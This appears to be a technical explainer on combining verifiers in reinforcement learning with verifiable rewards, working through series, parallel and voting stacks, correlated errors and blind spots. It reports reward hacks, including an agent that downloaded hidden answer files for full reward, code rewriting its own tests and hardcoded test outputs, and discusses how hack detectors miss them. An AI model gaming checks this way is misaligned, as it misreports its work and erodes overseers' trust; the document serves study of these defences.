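# Stacking reward checks: how missed hacks and wrongly penalized answers trade off

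## What is a reward check, and in what two ways can it be wrong?

A reward check is a program, or sometimes a second AI model, that reads an answer from a language model in training and accepts or rejects it. Accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and rejected ones earn 0, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The technical literature mostly calls such a check a verifier, and calls the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers use it for tasks where a computer can test the result, especially mathematics problems with a known final answer and programming problems with test cases.

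A check accepts some wrong answers, and the model may then learn to produce more of them. It also rejects some right answers, which the model may learn to avoid. One remedy for the first problem is to add more checks and reward an answer only if it passes them all. Each added check can catch wrong answers that the others missed, but it usually also rejects a few more right ones.

### From a verdict to a training signal

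The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training a language model. The established method at the time set rewards with a reward model, a neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple function that compares the answer with a known solution or tests whether it meets a stated constraint, then gives either a fixed reward or none.

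The algorithm in most of the work on faulty checks is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of it, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay it out, has four steps. The model in training, known as the policy, samples a group of answers to one question; each sampled answer is a rollout. The check scores every rollout. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group and computes an advantage:

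advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally, it updates the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If only the first answer in a group of four is right and the check makes no mistakes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

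If the check also accepts the second answer, which is wrong, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages +1, +1, −1, −1. The update now reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one, whose advantage has fallen from 1.73 to 1. If the check instead rejects all four answers, including the right one, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the worst case, the check rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. The accepted answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and the other three, including the right answer, have −0.58, so the update makes the right answer less likely. Because the algorithm scores each rollout against its group, one wrong verdict changes all four advantages.

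### The two error rates

Four quantities describe how well a check separates right answers from wrong ones.

- F, the wrong acceptance rate, is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts. Papers on RLVR call it the false positive rate.
- N, the wrong rejection rate, is the share of right answers that the check rejects, or the false negative rate.
- T = 1 − N is the share of right answers that the check accepts. Other names for it are the true positive rate and recall.
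- J = T − F is Youden's index, which measures how much more often the check accepts a right answer than a wrong one.

The statistician W. J. Youden introduced J in 1950 to summarize a diagnostic test's performance in a single number, according to *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a paper on baselines for yes-or-no predictions. When a check is used as a reward, a right answer earns T on average and a wrong answer earns F, so J is the difference between their average rewards. At J = 1 the check makes no errors. At J = 0 it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts give no information about correctness. Below 0, wrong answers earn more on average than right ones. J does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, so a check with F = 30% and N = 0 has the same J of 0.7 as one with F = 0 and N = 30%.

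Many papers instead report precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision depends as much on p, the share of all answers that are right, as on the check itself. It equals pT / (pT + (1 − p)F). The table applies one check, with F = 10% and N = 20%, to 1,000 answers at a time.

| Right answers among the 1,000 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
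| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |

J is 0.7 in every row, but precision, the share of rewards that go to right answers, depends on how often the model solves the question. It is about nine in ten when the model solves the question half the time, and about one in seven when the model solves it one time in fifty. Precision also rises over a successful training run, as the model gets more answers right, even if the check does not improve.

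Both kinds of error depend on what the designer chooses to count as a right answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on the errors of reward checks, point out that a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a wrong acceptance if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, describe a starker case in which an AI agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. The agent found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answer files and converted them into the required format. Its run passed ten tests and got full reward. Another agent earned the same reward by working from the data it was supposed to use. The two error rates make sense for such tasks only if a right answer means one that does the intended task, and by that standard the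 copied answer was wrong.

A reward hack is an answer that earns the reward without doing the intended task, though some papers use the term more broadly than others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies it to every wrong answer that the check accepts, whatever produced it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) separates deliberate-looking exploits, such as code that rewrites its own tests, from programs that look like honest attempts but contain a bug the tests don't catch. Both kinds raise F, and the update treats them the same way.

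### Series and parallel stacks

A stack is a set of two or more checks whose verdicts combine into one reward. In a series stack, an answer earns the reward only if every check accepts it (a logical AND). An ordinary test suite works this way, since a program usually has to pass every test. In a parallel stack, an answer needs only one check to accept it (a logical OR). Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a parallel stack in training for mathematics. Matching rules check each answer first, and a language model then checks only the answers that the rules reject.

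Adding a check in series can only turn acceptances into rejections, so F falls or stays the same and N rises or stays the same. Adding one in parallel can only turn rejections into acceptances, which reverses the direction of any change in F and N.

### A detector's false positive is a reward's false negative

Papers on reward hacking often use "false positive" and "false negative" with the opposite meanings, because a positive result means that the instrument detected its target. An answer check is meant to detect right answers, so its false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. A hack detector is meant to detect cheating, so its false positive is an honest answer that it flags. If flagged answers lose their reward, this is a wrong rejection and adds to N. The detector's false negative is a hack that it fails to flag, which is a wrong acceptance and adds to F.

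*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, uses "false positive" in the detector's sense. On problems with clear specifications, it records one false positive for GPT-5 as a judge, which flagged a legitimate program because the code contained an adjustable parameter. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) follows the same convention when it penalizes flagged answers in training. Moya and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. They assume a check without false negatives, meaning that it accepts every right answer, and a few pages later they analyze a monitor's false alarms, which are alarms about hacks that do not exist.

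Whether a rule for combining checks is an OR or an AND also depends on whether it is described in terms of flags or passes. In their more thorough procedure, Gabor and colleagues sent a solution to a human reviewer if any of five language-model judges or either of two other methods flagged it, which is an OR rule for detection. If any flag instead cancelled the reward, the checks would form a series stack, because an answer would have to pass all seven.

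### Which way each kind of check errs

Answer matching extracts the final answer, applies rules to standardize its notation, and compares it with an answer key. It errs mostly by rejecting right answers, because they can take forms that the rules do not cover, such as "180 minutes" where the key has "3 hours". Wrong answers seldom match the key by accident. Gupta and Joshi put the precision of rule-based matching on mathematics at 99% or more and its average T at 86 to 93%, so it rejects 7 to 14% of right answers. On general science questions, T drops to between 35 and 58%.

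Unit tests run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They err mostly by accepting wrong programs, because a program can fail on inputs that no test includes. Zhang reports that MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, averages 3.1 tests per task, and that an extended version averages 105.4. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an attacker with repeated attempts found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. That figure counts tasks with at least one such patch, whereas F depends on how often the model in training writes one.

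Language-model judges decide whether an answer is right, usually with access to a reference solution. They tend to err towards accepting answers, and some have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. The survey gives both error rates for a few checks, so J can be calculated for those.

| Check | F | N | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matching, on the MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
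| Language-model judge, on the MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

AceMath-7B-RM is a neural network, but like a rule-based matcher it errs by rejecting, and far more often. (Its F comes from artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.) Gupta and Joshi found enough cases of this sort to conclude that whether a check errs by accepting or rejecting depends on what it tests and who built it, not on its family. For example, a rule-based check for logic puzzles errs by accepting. The task is to find the general rule behind the labels on the given examples, but the check tests only whether the labels are right, and models learned to list the labels and skip the rule. Unit tests can also err by rejecting. When language models wrote new tests to repair leaky suites, 61.9% of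 those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Hack detectors are the most natural checks for developers to stack on another check, and the evidence on them conflicts. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested language models on 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them clean. GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score is a macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class, hacked and clean, and averages the two results. It is not the share of hacks found. A detector that never flagged anything would score about 33% on that mix. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no clean transcripts but missed most of the hacks, so as a reward check it would have had an N of zero and a high F. Only 3.5% of the clean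 transcripts were flagged unanimously.

Gabor and colleagues saw much better detection. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges. However, the data contained only 12 hacks, and the researchers assumed that any solution no method flagged was clean, so a hack that fooled every detector could not have been counted as a miss. The hacks in *EvilGenie* were also mostly blunt, such as a program with the expected test outputs written into it, while Deshpande and colleagues had their transcripts generated to be subtle. Detection also depends on the information available to the detector. On the runs that Zheng and colleagues labeled, a detector that read only the transcript was 36% accurate, while a method with access to records from the surrounding computer system was 96% accurate.

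Developers can partly control the balance between a detector's two errors. Many detectors output a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the detector flags an answer. Wong and colleagues set theirs to flag 5% of the honest answers in a validation set. This fixes the detector's contribution to N at about 5%, at least for answers like those in the validation set, while F depends on the quality of the detector.

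### Random and systematic errors

Two checks with the same F and N can still affect training differently. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A check with random errors behaves like a perfect check whose verdicts are sometimes flipped at random, and its F and N stay constant however the model changes. An error is systematic if it depends on some other feature of the question or the answer. For example, a check may accept any answer that is close to the correct number or contains a certain word, or it may reject right answers in a particular format.

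Random error is easy to simulate, and many experiments add it on purpose. Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy by flipping correct labels at random, which leaves the model no pattern to learn. But the errors of real checks mostly have a pattern. A unit test returns the same result on the same program every time, so if it misses a bug once, it will miss that bug on every later rollout, as Zhang stresses.

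Systematic errors make F and N depend on the model as well as on the check. Suppose a check accepts every answer that contains the word "certainly" and makes no other mistakes. If 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the word at the start of training, F measured then is 1%. If the model later uses the word in every answer, F rises to 100%, even though the check hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic wrong acceptance exploitable when the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. A model that never writes "certainly" is never rewarded for it, so training can't reinforce it.

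## How do the error rates combine when the checks err independently?

If the checks in a stack err independently, we can calculate the stack's error rates from theirs by multiplying probabilities. Independence here means that among wrong answers, one check's verdict doesn't help predict another's, and the same holds among right answers. Two good checks still agree on most answers overall, because both respond to whether the answer is right. Real checks often share mistakes, so the independent case is only a baseline.

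The running example is a check with F = 0.20 and N = 0.05. It accepts 20% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, so J = 0.75. Each stack combines different checks that all have these rates. The rates stay fixed, which assumes the model doesn't learn to exploit any of the checks.

### Series and parallel

Suppose 1,000 wrong answers go through three such checks in series. The first check accepts 200 of them. The second errs independently of the first, so it accepts 20% of those 200, just as it would of any other wrong answers. That leaves 40, and the third check leaves 8. The stack's F is therefore 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008. Of 1,000 right answers, 950 survive the first check, about 903 the second and 857 the third, so T is 0.857 and N is 0.143. For n checks in series:

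F = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ

T = T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ

Each check in the example divides the stack's F by five. The rate of wrong rejections grows much more slowly, roughly by addition. Three checks with N = 0.05 give a combined rate of 0.143, slightly below the sum of 0.15.

In a parallel stack, an answer misses the reward only if every check rejects it. The rejection rates are now the ones that multiply:

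F = 1 − (1 − F₁) × (1 − F₂) × … × (1 − Fₙ)

N = N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₙ

Three of the example checks in parallel reject 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 51.2% of wrong answers, so F is 0.488. N is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0001. The stack rewards nearly every right answer, but also almost half of the wrong ones. Its J is 0.512, well below the 0.75 of a single check.

These rules come from medical and veterinary testing, where a positive result corresponds to an acceptance and the disease to a right answer. T is the test's sensitivity and 1 − F its specificity. Ausvet's online calculator for veterinarians, *Sensitivity and specificity of two tests used in parallel or series*, gives the rules for two tests and cites a 1995 textbook of veterinary epidemiology. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) names Hershey and colleagues, who published in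 the 1980s, among the first to treat sequences of tests mathematically. Medical papers also call the series rule "believe the negative" and the parallel rule "believe the positive".

The terms "series" and "parallel" have different meanings in different fields. Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site, uses them to describe timing. Serial tests follow one another, parallel tests happen at about the same time, and the results of either kind can be combined with AND or OR. In veterinary usage, and for the reward checks in this report, series means AND and parallel means OR, whatever the timing.

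### Votes and mixed stacks

Between the two extremes lies the k-of-n rule, which rewards an answer if at least k of the n checks accept it. A series stack is the n-of-n case and a parallel stack the 1-of-n case, as Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, notes. If all the checks have the same F, the stack's F is the chance of k or more acceptances in n tries:

F(k of n) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × Fʲ × (1 − F)ⁿ⁻ʲ

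C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j checks out of n. The same formula with T in place of F gives the stack's T. For two of three, the formula reduces to 3F² − 2F³, so the stack in the example has F = 0.104 and T = 0.993.

This majority vote has lower rates of both errors than a single check, which neither a series nor a parallel stack can achieve. This holds whenever F and N are both below one half, because 3F² − 2F³ is smaller than F exactly when F is below one half, and the same is true for N. Its J of 0.889 is the highest of any stack in the table below, but it accepts 13 times as many wrong answers as three checks in series.

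| Stack | F | N | J | Precision if 20% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.54 |
| Two in series | 0.040 | 0.098 | 0.863 | 0.85 |
| Three in series | 0.008 | 0.143 | 0.849 | 0.96 |
| Four in series | 0.002 | 0.185 | 0.813 | 0.99 |
| Three in parallel | 0.488 | 0.0001 | 0.512 | 0.34 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.007 | 0.889 | 0.70 |
| Either of two, and also a third | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.876 | 0.77 |

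*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies these rules to a single judge. A language model checked each chain of thought three times, and the researchers reported how many chains passed all three attempts, most of them, or at least one. They point out that the false positive rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts if a chain must pass all of them, as does the false negative rate if it needs to pass only one. Both results require the attempts to be independent, which is doubtful when one model makes all three.

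Some stacks, like the one Huang and colleagues used for mathematics, run the second check only when the first rejects an answer. An answer then earns the reward if the first check accepts it, or if the first rejects it and the second accepts it, so F = F₁ + (1 − F₁) × F₂. For two of the example checks, that is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36, the same value the parallel formula gives. Running the checks in sequence saves some runs of the second check but leaves the error rates the same as in a parallel stack.

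A mixed stack combines AND with OR. For example, a developer might reward an answer if either of two answer checks accepts it and a hack detector doesn't flag it. If all three have the example rates, the two answer checks in parallel have F = 0.36 and N = 0.0025. Adding the hack detector in series gives F = 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072 and T = 0.9975 × 0.95 = 0.948. This stack's J is close to that of a majority vote, but the stack accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects more right ones.

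Mixed rules can be much better than plain ones when the tests differ. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, analyzed three rapid antigen tests for COVID-19. The Siemens test had a median sensitivity of 68.7% and no false positives. The Abbott and Innova tests had sensitivities of 74.8% and 68.1%, with false positive rates of 0.3% and 1%. One of their efficient rules counts a patient as infected if the Siemens test is positive or both of the others are. If the tests err independently, this rule raises the sensitivity to about 85%, with a false positive rate of 0.003%.

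There are 16 rules for combining two verdicts into one, 256 for three verdicts and 65,536 for four. Böttcher and colleagues used a program to compute the sensitivity and specificity of every rule and keep those on the efficient frontier. For two tests that both beat chance, the only efficient options are AND, OR and one of the two tests alone.

### When one more check in series is worth adding

In the table, J rises from 0.750 to 0.863 with the second check in series, then falls to 0.849 and 0.813. To see why, take a stack with rates F and T, and add a check in series whose own rates are f and t. J was T − F and becomes Tt − Ff, so it changes by

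(Tt − Ff) − (T − F) = F(1 − f) − T(1 − t)

F(1 − f) is the share of all wrong answers that the old stack accepts but the new check rejects. T(1 − t) is the share of all right answers that the old stack accepts but the new check rejects. J rises only if F(1 − f) exceeds T(1 − t).

For the second check in the example, the gain is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160 and the loss is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.048, so J goes up by 0.112. For the third, the gain is only 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032 and the loss is 0.9025 × 0.05 = 0.045, so J goes down by 0.013. The third check is as accurate as the others, but it has far fewer wrong answers left to catch and almost as many right ones to wrongly penalize. No third check with N = 0.05 could raise J here, because catching every remaining wrong answer would gain only 0.040, less than the 0.045 loss. A third check with f = 0.20 would need an N below about 3.5% to raise J.

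The condition is equivalent to T/F < (1 − f)/(1 − t). The left side is how many times more likely the stack is to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and the right side is how many times more likely the new check is to reject a wrong answer than a right one. The condition holds with one check in place (4.75 < 16) but not with two (22.6 > 16). Medical statisticians use such likelihood ratios for the same purpose. In a 2002 paper, Macaskill, Walter and colleagues used them to judge whether a Pap smear and a test for the HPV virus work better together than either does alone. If the ratios didn't favor either option, the researchers compared the expected numbers of extra true and false positives.

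Counting answers in this way can change whether a new check seems worth adding. Among 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, the third check in the example rejects about 26 wrong answers and 9 right ones that the first two checks accepted. J falls because it is based on the share of each group rejected, and 9 out of 200 is a larger share than 26 out of 800. A developer willing to give up one correctly rewarded answer to block two hacks would still benefit from adding the check.

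Adding a check in series always raises precision, provided that the check is better than chance. The ratio of right to wrong answers among those rewarded is pT / ((1 − p)F), where p is the share of all answers that are right, and the new check multiplies this ratio by t/f. In the example t/f is 4.75, so the ratio goes from 1.19 to 5.6 to 27, and precision from 0.54 to 0.85 to 0.96. Precision can't show a developer when to stop adding checks, because it doesn't reflect how many right answers the stack rejects. J does reflect this, and Gupta and Joshi describe it as the factor by which random errors scale the learning signal.

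By the same algebra, adding a check in parallel changes J by Nt − (1 − F)f, where N and F belong to the old stack. The first term is the share of right answers that the new check rescues, and the second is the share of wrong answers that it lets in. On the survey's MATH-500 problems, the rule-based matcher had F = 0 and N = 10.4%, and the language-model judge had F = 33.6% and N = 16.2%. If their errors were independent, using the judge to recheck the answers that the matcher rejected would rescue 8.7% of right answers and let in 33.6% of wrong ones, lowering J from 0.90 to 0.65. A judge used this way could raise J only if its own F were below 10.4%, because the matcher rejects only that share of right answers.

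A parallel check does better when the first test misses many cases. Ohio State University's *Diagnostic Testing in Parallel*, a teaching page for veterinarians, gives an example with 1,000 animals, 100 of them infected. The first test has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 90%, so it misses 35 infected animals. Every animal that tests negative then gets a second test, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It detects 31 of the 35 missed animals and wrongly flags 81 healthy ones. Sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity drops to 81%, so J rises from 0.55 to 0.77. Precision falls from 41.9% to 36% because healthy animals outnumber infected ones nine to one.

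### The order of the checks changes the cost

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reordering the checks in a series or parallel stack leaves F and N unchanged. Order does affect how much computation the stack uses, since a series stack can stop at the first rejection and a parallel stack at the first acceptance.

Suppose one example check is a set of unit tests that costs 1 unit per answer and another is a language-model judge that costs 20. If 20% of answers are right, each check accepts 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 35% of all answers. If the unit tests run first, the judge runs only on the 35% they accept, and the average cost per answer is 1 + 0.35 × 20 = 8. If the judge runs first, the average is 20 + 0.35 × 1 = 20.35. Running both on every answer costs 21. All three procedures have F = 0.04 and N = 0.098.

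The savings can be large in medicine too. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) lists a $19 stool test for colorectal cancer and a $649 DNA-based one. If 2% of patients have the disease and a patient counts as positive only when both tests are positive, the tests' error rates imply an average cost of about $51 per patient with the cheap test first and $651 with the expensive one first.

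Ünlüyurt gives the exact rule for ordering independent tests. In a series stack, they should run in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of rejection. A parallel stack uses the probability of acceptance instead. The guide to epiR, a software package for veterinary epidemiology, recommends starting with the cheaper or faster test, which is usually right but ignores how often each test ends the process. For example, a series stack might contain a format check that costs 1 unit and rejects 5% of answers, and a test suite that costs 4 and rejects 65%. The ratios are 20 and about 6, so the test suite should go first even though it costs four times as much. The average cost is then 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 4.35, compared with 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.80 for the other order.

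Reward checks only partly meet the rule's assumption, because even if their errors are independent, their verdicts all depend on whether the answer is correct. In the example, 20% of all answers are right, compared with 54% of those that pass the first check, so the second check accepts 61% of the answers it sees instead of 35%. For two checks, the rule still gives the cheapest order. For longer stacks with dependent verdicts, finding the cheapest order is hard in general (NP-complete, according to Ünlüyurt), though a developer with three checks can compare all six orders.

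The share of right answers also affects which kind of stack runs the fewest checks. When 20% of answers are right, a series stack of the three example checks runs an average of 1.56 checks per answer. A parallel stack runs 2.16, and a majority vote runs 2.28 because it needs the third check only when the first two disagree. By a formula that Böttcher and colleagues derive for two tests, series runs fewer checks than parallel in this example as long as fewer than 40% of answers are right. A series stack runs more checks as training raises the share of right answers, reaching 2.53 per answer when 80% are right.

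### The Viola-Jones face detector

The classic engineered series stack is the face detector in Viola and Jones (2001), *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. To find faces in video as it played, the detector had to examine a huge number of small windows in each image, nearly all of them without a face. It used a cascade of 38 classifiers, each of which could reject a window for good. A classifier that used two simple patterns of light and dark could keep every face in a validation set while passing only 40% of the other windows. Later stages used more patterns, for a total of 6,061 across the cascade, but most windows failed at the first or second stage, so the detector evaluated only about 10 patterns per window. It ran roughly 15 times faster than a leading earlier system.

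*Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), the journal version, gives the arithmetic behind the design. Ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and pass 30% of non-faces would together keep 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of faces and pass 0.30¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, of non-faces. Passing only 30% of non-faces is easy to achieve, and keeping 99% of faces at each stage makes a long cascade possible. Ten checks with the example's N of 0.05 would reject about 40% of what they were meant to keep.

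When right answers are very rare, a developer who needs most acceptances to be correct has to add stages far past the point where J is highest. In this design, J peaks at about 0.95 with four stages and falls to 0.90 by the tenth. The test images contained 507 faces among roughly 75 million windows. Four stages would have found about 487 faces and made some 600,000 false detections, whereas ten would have found about 459 faces and made about 440 false detections.

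The product formula holds for the cascade even though its stages do not err independently. Viola and Jones define each stage's rates on only the windows that reach it, and rates defined this way can always be multiplied. Because earlier stages remove the easy cases, a later stage with the same detection rate passes a larger share of the non-faces it sees than it would of typical ones. A developer who instead measures each check separately on all answers and multiplies the rates is assuming that the checks err independently.

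On the test images, the 2001 detector found 91.4% of the faces with 50 false detections, or about one per 1.5 million windows. A stricter setting cut the false detections to 10 but found only 76.1% of the faces. When Viola and Jones combined three similarly trained detectors by majority vote, the vote found 81.1% of the faces, again with 10 false detections. If each detector had found 76.1% of the faces and the three had erred independently, the vote would have found about 86%, with almost no false detections. Viola and Jones attributed the modest gain to correlated errors.

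## What changes when the checks make the same mistakes?

If two of the example checks accept exactly the same wrong answers, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and F stays at 0.20 instead of falling to 0.04. Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere between this case and independence. To find out where a pair falls, a developer needs to measure how often both checks accept the same answer, separately for right and wrong answers.

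### Adding the overlap to the rules

A covariance measures how much more often two checks accept the same answer than they would if they erred independently. Let W be the covariance among wrong answers and R the covariance among right ones:

W = (share of wrong answers that both checks accept) − F₁ × F₂

R = (share of right answers that both checks accept) − T₁ × T₂

Both are zero if the checks err independently. (One check's errors can also be correlated across several answers to the same question, which affects training in a different way.) For two checks in series:

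F = F₁ × F₂ + W

T = T₁ × T₂ + R

For two checks in parallel:

F = F₁ + F₂ − F₁ × F₂ − W

N = N₁ × N₂ + R

Compared with independent checks, J changes by R − W in series and by W − R in parallel. Shared wrong acceptances therefore hurt a series stack, because the second check misses the hacks it was supposed to catch. Shared wrong rejections help it, because a right answer that both checks reject loses its reward only once. In parallel, both effects are reversed. Fanshawe and colleagues give the same rules for medical tests.

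The overlap has limits. Two checks can't both accept more wrong answers than the stricter one accepts alone, so the joint share is at most the smaller of F₁ and F₂. It is at least F₁ + F₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. The same bounds hold for right answers, with T in place of F. For two of the example checks in series, they give these ranges:

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
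|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| N | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.100 |

The true value of F can be five times the value calculated by assuming independence, while N can be only slightly higher than its calculated value. A developer who multiplies the rates may therefore greatly overestimate how many hacks the stack will catch, but will underestimate how many right answers it rejects only slightly, if at all. If the checks share all their wrong acceptances and none of their wrong rejections, J is 0.70, lower than the 0.75 of a single check.

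Researchers often report a correlation, ρ, which is the covariance rescaled so that it can't exceed 1. For two checks with the same F, W = ρ × F × (1 − F). Likewise, if they have the same T, R = ρ × T × (1 − T). In the example, W is 0.16ρ and R is 0.0475ρ, so equally strong positive correlations in the two groups raise the combined F more than they lower the combined N when the checks run in series. With ρ = 0.5 in both groups, the combined F rises from 0.040 to 0.120, N falls from 0.098 to 0.074, and J drops from 0.863 to 0.806.

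### The asymmetry in medical data

epiR's *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a page of software documentation, includes counts for two tests for infectious salmon anaemia. One test looks for antibodies and the other (PCR) for genetic material. Of 176 infected animals, 134 tested positive on both, 29 on PCR alone, 4 on the antibody test alone and 9 on neither. The tests' sensitivities are 0.784 and 0.926, so independent tests would both detect 72.6% of infected animals. The actual share is 76.1%, which makes R 0.035. Among 574 uninfected animals, the antibody test gave 28 false positives and PCR gave 12, with no animal in common. Independence predicts about 0.6 animals in common, so W is practically zero.

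| Rule | Error | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | Infected animals missed (N) | 27.4% | 23.9% |
| Series | Uninfected animals flagged (F) | 0.1% | 0% |
| Parallel | Infected animals missed (N) | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Parallel | Uninfected animals flagged (F) | 6.9% | 7.0% |

The same overlap lowers N by 3.5 points in series and raises it by 3.5 points in parallel. The relative change is larger in parallel, where the rule misses nine infected animals instead of about three.

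These two tests suit a series stack because they share misses but not false positives. The page's other example is much worse. Three tests for the bacterium *Brucella suis* wrongly flag 10.5%, 9.5% and 8.5% of uninfected dogs. Independent tests would all flag the same uninfected dog less than 0.1% of the time, but the covariances on the page imply about 6.9%. Requiring all three tests to be positive would remove only a fifth of the false positives of the best single test. (The page prints a specificity of 100% for this rule, which its own covariances rule out.)

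Even a weak correlation between checks can make a small F several times larger. Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994), in *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, ran two thyroid hormone tests on 441 people with normal thyroid function and on patients with thyroid disorders. In the normal group, the two results had a correlation of only 0.28. If a diagnosis required both tests to be positive, 0.2% of this group would be diagnosed if the tests were independent, but the actual figure was 1.4%. Chiecchio and colleagues suggest that the average correlation was a poor guide to the extreme values, which cause the false positives.

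The patients' results were more strongly correlated, and the rule's sensitivity was 61.7% instead of the predicted 51.6%. This raised J to about 0.60, from a predicted 0.51. But with one ill person for every 81 healthy ones, precision was only 35.1%, compared with the predicted 73.5%. When right answers are this rare, extra wrong acceptances lower precision far more than extra right acceptances raise it.

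Running the same check twice is likely to repeat its mistakes. Fanshawe and colleagues analyzed data from patients who took the same stool test for colorectal cancer twice. The first test detected nine of ten cancers, and the second missed the same one. Treating a patient as positive if either test was positive therefore left sensitivity at 90%, rather than the 99% expected if the tests' errors were independent, and it wrongly flagged 48 more of the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but repeated mistakes are also a problem when a language-model judge checks an answer several times.

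### A blind spot that every check shares

Suppose that 5% of wrong answers fool every check the developer could add. Each example check still has an F of 0.20 overall, so it must accept 15.8% of the other wrong answers (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20). If the checks err independently on those, n checks in series have

F = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158ⁿ

The table assumes that the checks still err independently on right answers.

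| Checks in series | F if independent | F with the blind spot | N | J with the blind spot | Precision with the blind spot, if 20% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.829 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.143 | 0.804 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.764 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.226 | 0.724 | 0.79 |

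Three checks accept 5.4% of wrong answers, almost seven times as many as independent checks would, and adding more checks never brings F below 5%. Each added check still rejects another 5% of the remaining right answers, so J is lower with five checks than with one.

Precision also stops rising, which can't happen with independent checks that are better than chance. Blind-spot answers make up 25% of the wrong answers that survive the first check, 68% of those that survive the second and 93% of those that survive the third. By the fifth check, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are blind-spot answers, so it accepts 99% of the wrong answers it sees but only 95% of the right ones, which is worse than chance.

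*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the same survivorship effect and calls the resulting limit on reliability a "blind-spot ceiling". The paper argues that the problem is likely when the checker shares a model family or training data with the model it checks. It cites tests of 14 open models, which missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same ones when the errors came from outside.

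The limit is hard to spot from pairwise correlations, which are only 0.21 among wrong answers in the example. It matters less for looser stacks, which accept many wrong answers anyway. A two-of-three vote has an F of 0.114 with the blind spot and 0.104 without it.

If the checks instead reject some of the same right answers, a series stack has a lower N than it would if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each check has an N of 0.05, and all of them reject the same 2% of right answers, perhaps because of an unusual format. Three checks in series then have an N of 0.107 instead of 0.143. In parallel, N can't fall below 0.02, however many checks are added.

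All these figures assume a fixed mix of wrong answers. F rises if the model learns to produce wrong answers that pass every check.

### Why separately built checks fail together

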